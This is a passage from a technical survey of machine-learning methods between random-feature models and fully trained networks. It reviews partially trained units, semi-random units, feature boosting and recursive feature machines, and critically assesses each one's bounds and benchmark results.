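| Layers, one at a time | Random feature boosting | Each step, for squared error | The layers taken together |
| Distance between inputs | Recursive feature machine | The kernel fit in each round | The sequence of rounds |

The last three methods avoid gradient descent on hidden weights by adapting in rounds and solving a convex problem in each. But solving every round exactly doesn't solve the whole problem exactly, because early choices limit later ones.

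### Training some of the units

He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, studied networks in which a share P of the hidden units is trainable and the rest stay random. P = 0 gives a random feature model and P = 1 a fully trained network. For one hidden layer with N units, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most of order

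[(P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · N / log(N/δ)]^(−α).

This holds for every function of norm 1 in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The exponent α > 1 describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay.

The constants κ₀ and κ₁ measure how far the distributions of the frozen and trainable units, respectively, are from leverage-score sampling, where 1 is a perfect match. If some useful kind of unit appears 50 times less often than under leverage-score sampling, the corresponding constant is at least 50. When κ₁ = 1, one trainable unit counts as much in the bound as κ₀ frozen ones.

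In He and colleagues' main example, the inputs lie on a sphere in five dimensions (d = 5) and the units are ReLUs. They multiply each frozen unit's shift by an initialization scale of 10, then rescale its weights and shift to a joint length of 1. Shifts this large waste about five in six units, which don't bend anywhere on the sphere and so are either zero or linear there. With κ₀ = 68 and α = 1.75, they find that training about 4.1% of the units achieves 90% of the improvement in the bound from P = 0 to P = 1.

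Capturing 90% of the improvement makes the bound only ten times smaller, while training every unit makes it 1,600 times smaller. The 4.1% figure also depends on a favorable value of κ₀. He and colleagues prove that for small errors the actual mismatch lies between about 17 and 34, and with those values the same formula gives 8% to 16%. With an initialization scale of 1, which suits the kernel much better, the formula gives 38%.

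The bound is also little help in estimating the gap to fully trained networks. It covers only functions in the kernel's space, which excludes even a single ReLU neuron. The proof draws the trainable units by leverage score, without using the particular target, instead of training them. So at P = 1 the bound describes a well-designed random feature model. A trained network could do better, or worse if gradient descent gets stuck, since the fit is non-convex whenever P is above zero.

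The experiments measured training error on functions of one or two variables, not accuracy on image benchmarks. One experiment fitted a network with four hidden layers of 64 units each to a function of two variables. Training two units per layer reduced the squared error from 0.17 to 0.0016, which is 99% of the possible improvement. Training all the units reduced it to 0.000004.

Frozen units can still be useful alongside trained ones. He et al. constructed a network with two hidden layers for a target that depends on x₂ and x₃, although nearly all the random first-layer units respond only to x₁. Four trained units in the first layer can supply |x₂| and |x₃|, and 40 frozen units in the second layer turn these into approximate squares. The error is at most 0.00003, compared with a bound of 0.0014 for a network with the same number of units in a single hidden layer.

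### Training half of every unit

*Deep Semi-Random Features for Nonlinear Function Approximation* (Kawaguchi, Xie and colleagues, 2017) splits each unit into a random part and a trained part. The unit outputs w·x + w₀ when r·x + r₀ is positive and zero otherwise. The random numbers r and r₀ stay fixed and determine where the unit is active, while training adjusts w and w₀, which determine its output there.

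With one hidden layer, the fitting problem is non-convex, but Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that every local minimum is a global one. When the model has a single output, this is because each unit's output weight only multiplies w and w₀, so one can merge them into one set of coefficients. The prediction is then linear in all the unknowns, and ridge regression can fit it. The merged model is the hidden-weight part of the tangent model of a random ReLU network, so it has the same limits as other models with fixed features. In deeper networks, the guarantee covers only the last two layers, with the earlier ones held fixed.

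The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10 for a network with two convolutional layers. These are historical results.

| Type of unit | Original width | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained ReLU | 16.3% | – | – | – |
| Semi-random | 21.4% | 17.4% | 18.7% | – |
| Random | 59.2% | 55.8% | 49.8% | 40.7% |

At the original width, training half of each unit closed almost nine tenths of the gap. But the random units were a weak baseline, since the million random features of Daniely and colleagues had an error of only 27%. Each semi-random unit also has as many trained weights as an ordinary ReLU unit, so there is no saving in training. The result does suggest that a deep network can lose little accuracy when the regions in which its units are active depend on random weights.

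### Adapting which features to draw

Features can also be drawn at random from a learned distribution. Hertrich and Neumayer (2024), in *Generative Feature Training of Thin 2-Layer Networks*, use a second neural network, the generator, to turn Gaussian noise into hidden weights. In each training step, they draw 100 features, find the best output weights by ridge regression, and adjust the generator by gradient descent to reduce the remaining error. An optional last stage fine-tunes the individual features.

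One test function was 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, with five more inputs that have no effect. Trained on 200 examples, the method had a squared error of 0.0045, or 0.0002 with fine-tuning. The best conventionally trained network with 100 hidden units had an error of 1.55, and HARFE, which keeps a few of many random features, had an error of 3.98.

The advantage was smaller and less consistent on real data. On the Airfoil dataset, the error was 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the best trained network, but on the CCPP power plant dataset, a trained ReLU network had a slightly lower error, 0.067 compared with 0.068.

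This method trains far more weights than the final network contains. With ten inputs, the generator has over 500,000 weights, while the network it produces has about 1,200. Fine-tuning also adjusts every feature separately, so the result is a fully trained network, trained in an unusual way. The comparison therefore shows mainly that ordinary gradient descent does badly on such narrow networks, a point Hertrich and Neumayer also emphasise. Their method takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because each step solves a linear system for all of them, and it can't process the data in batches.

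For any given draw, the output weights still have a closed form, but the search for a good distribution is non-convex. Rahimi and Recht's approximation proof holds for any distribution, so a learned one can make the constant C much smaller. Their bound for learning from n examples no longer applies directly, because it assumes the distribution doesn't depend on those examples.

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Residual-Guided Randomized Neural Networks*, avoid gradient descent by drawing more units than they need. They start with a linear fit to the inputs. At each stage they draw 50 to 200 random units, keep between one and four of them, and refit all the output weights by ridge regression. To choose the units, they compute a score for each candidate,

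(g·r)² / (‖g‖² + λ),

where g lists the unit's values on the training examples and r lists the current errors. The score is the exact drop in the ridge objective from adding that unit while leaving the other weights alone.

In the worked example with the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the best straight line is the constant 2/3, which leaves errors of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. With λ = 0, the unit max(0, x − 1) scores 1/9 and max(0, x − 0.5) scores 1/90. The method would select the first, and refitting would give 1 − x + 2 max(0, x − 1), which equals |x − 1| everywhere. This fixes the unlucky draw without moving any bend, but only if the candidates include a unit that bends near 1. In high dimensions, even 200 candidates may not include one that points in a useful direction.

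Akhtar and colleagues prove that the training objective never rises from one stage to the next. This guarantee is weak because it holds for any added units, even useless ones, since their weights can be set to zero. It doesn't imply that the selected units are the best set or that the error on new data falls.

On 32 datasets with two classes, selection raised the average accuracy of a random vector functional link network from 80.9% to 82.9%. On 39 datasets with more classes, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.9%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Akhtar and colleagues chose each model's settings on the same data splits they used to report accuracy, and the new method had more settings to choose from. They didn't test fully trained networks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap selection closes.

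### Adding layers one at a time

Simply stacking random layers can make a model worse, because a random layer may discard information that later layers need. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025), in *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, instead use each random layer to correct the one before. The model describes every input by a list of numbers, Φ, which can start out as the input itself. At layer t, it computes random features f_t from the input and the current list, then updates the list:

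Φ_t = Φ_{t−1} + η A_t f_t.

The weights inside f_t stay frozen. For squared error, one least-squares fit finds the matrix A_t that best reduces the remaining error, and a second updates the output weights. The step size η limits how far each layer changes the list. For classification, A_t follows the gradient of the loss instead, and a convex solver updates the output weights because they have no closed form.

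The table shows average results on a standard collection of classification datasets, with at most 5,000 examples from each.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.1% | 0.2 seconds |
| One layer of random features | 84.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Fully trained network | 85.1% | 20.9 seconds |
| Random feature boosting | 85.3% | 2.5 seconds |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 85.3% | 3.9 seconds |

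Boosting closed the gap to the trained network in an eighth of the time, but the gap was only 0.6 points. Both random feature models sampled their features using the training data, so the results don't apply directly to features drawn without that data.

Zozoulenko and colleagues also tested four datasets with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 examples. Boosting beat a single random layer on all four, but fully trained networks overtook boosting on three of them as the training set grew.

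The model also keeps some theoretical guarantees. Zozoulenko and colleagues bound how far its expected loss exceeds that of the best comparable network, provided that each layer's random features can follow the gradient closely enough and each layer gets a fresh share of the data. The part of the bound that reflects limited data grows quickly with depth, so a ten-layer model would need over a thousand times as many examples as a one-layer model to keep that part from growing.

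### Learning which directions matter

A recursive feature machine adapts the kernel. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the algorithm, which needs no backpropagation:

1. Fit a kernel regression, using the ordinary distance between inputs.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function f at every training input, and average the products of these gradients with themselves: M = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ. This matrix is the average gradient outer product.
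3. Fit the kernel regression again with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) as the squared distance, and return to step 2.

Suppose the fitted function depends only on x₁ + x₂. Every gradient then points along (1, 1), and the new distance depends only on the difference between the two inputs' sums. The kernel treats inputs with the same sum as identical, so the model no longer needs examples to learn that their other differences don't matter. RFFNet's relevance weights can't do this, because they only rescale each input variable separately.

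The matrix can also capture directions that a single gradient step misses, such as u in the target |u·x|. Multiplying each gradient by itself removes the sign, so opposite slopes no longer cancel. But the first round is ordinary kernel regression, and if it has too little data to learn anything about the target, its gradients won't reveal u.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks emphasise the same directions. On four CelebA face classification tasks, the matrix WᵀW of a trained network's first-layer weights W had a correlation above 0.97 with the network's gradient outer product.

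The method has done best on tables of data. *xRFM* (2025) combines it with a tree that splits the data into groups, so different directions can matter in each group. It had the best performance on 100 regression tasks and was competitive with the leading methods on 200 classification tasks. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), recursive feature machines also close the gap with neural networks on certain vision tasks.

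These results come from exact kernels, so they don't show what a few thousand random features could do. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deeper version that is closer to a random feature model. Each layer transforms the data with a learned matrix M and passes the result through random, untrained units.

Each round has a closed-form solution, but guarantees for the whole sequence of rounds are harder to obtain. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that when f is linear, the algorithm generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical method for finding simple solutions. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) extends the linear analysis to noisy data with several outputs. Neither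 result covers the nonlinear kernels used in practice.

### Where recursive feature machines still trail

Arithmetic with remainders is a useful test because the right answer is always known. In addition modulo 61, for example, 40 + 30 gives 9, the remainder after dividing 70 by 61. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) studied recursive feature machines on such tasks. With clean data, the machines reach perfect accuracy, as neural networks do.

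Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that this equality disappears when some of the training answers are wrong. The neural network and the recursive feature machine both trained on half of the possible pairs of numbers, with up to 32% of the answers replaced by wrong ones. The neural network's accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed above 80%, but the recursive feature machine's was 68 percentage points lower when 32% of the answers were wrong.

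When Pasternak gave a kernel the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% wrong answers, the kernel's accuracy was close to perfect at every noise level, so the kernel itself wasn't the problem. With noisy answers, building the right structure into random features also worked much better than trying to learn the directions with the recursive feature machine. The structure was circulant, meaning that each row of weights is a shifted copy of the row above, and it suits modular arithmetic much as convolution suits images.

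Recursive feature machines also fell behind when Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of distinct pairs, not on how unevenly they were distributed.

Pasternak's modified version multiplies the training answers by the inverse of the kernel matrix before fitting, uses a larger ridge penalty and averages M over several rounds. On average, it closed 64% of the gap caused by noise. When each number was encoded as its remainders after division by three smaller numbers, the modified version beat the neural network in five of six comparisons. However, Pasternak reports the highest test accuracy reached during training, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use. Pasternak also didn't test the modification on images, text or ordinary tables.
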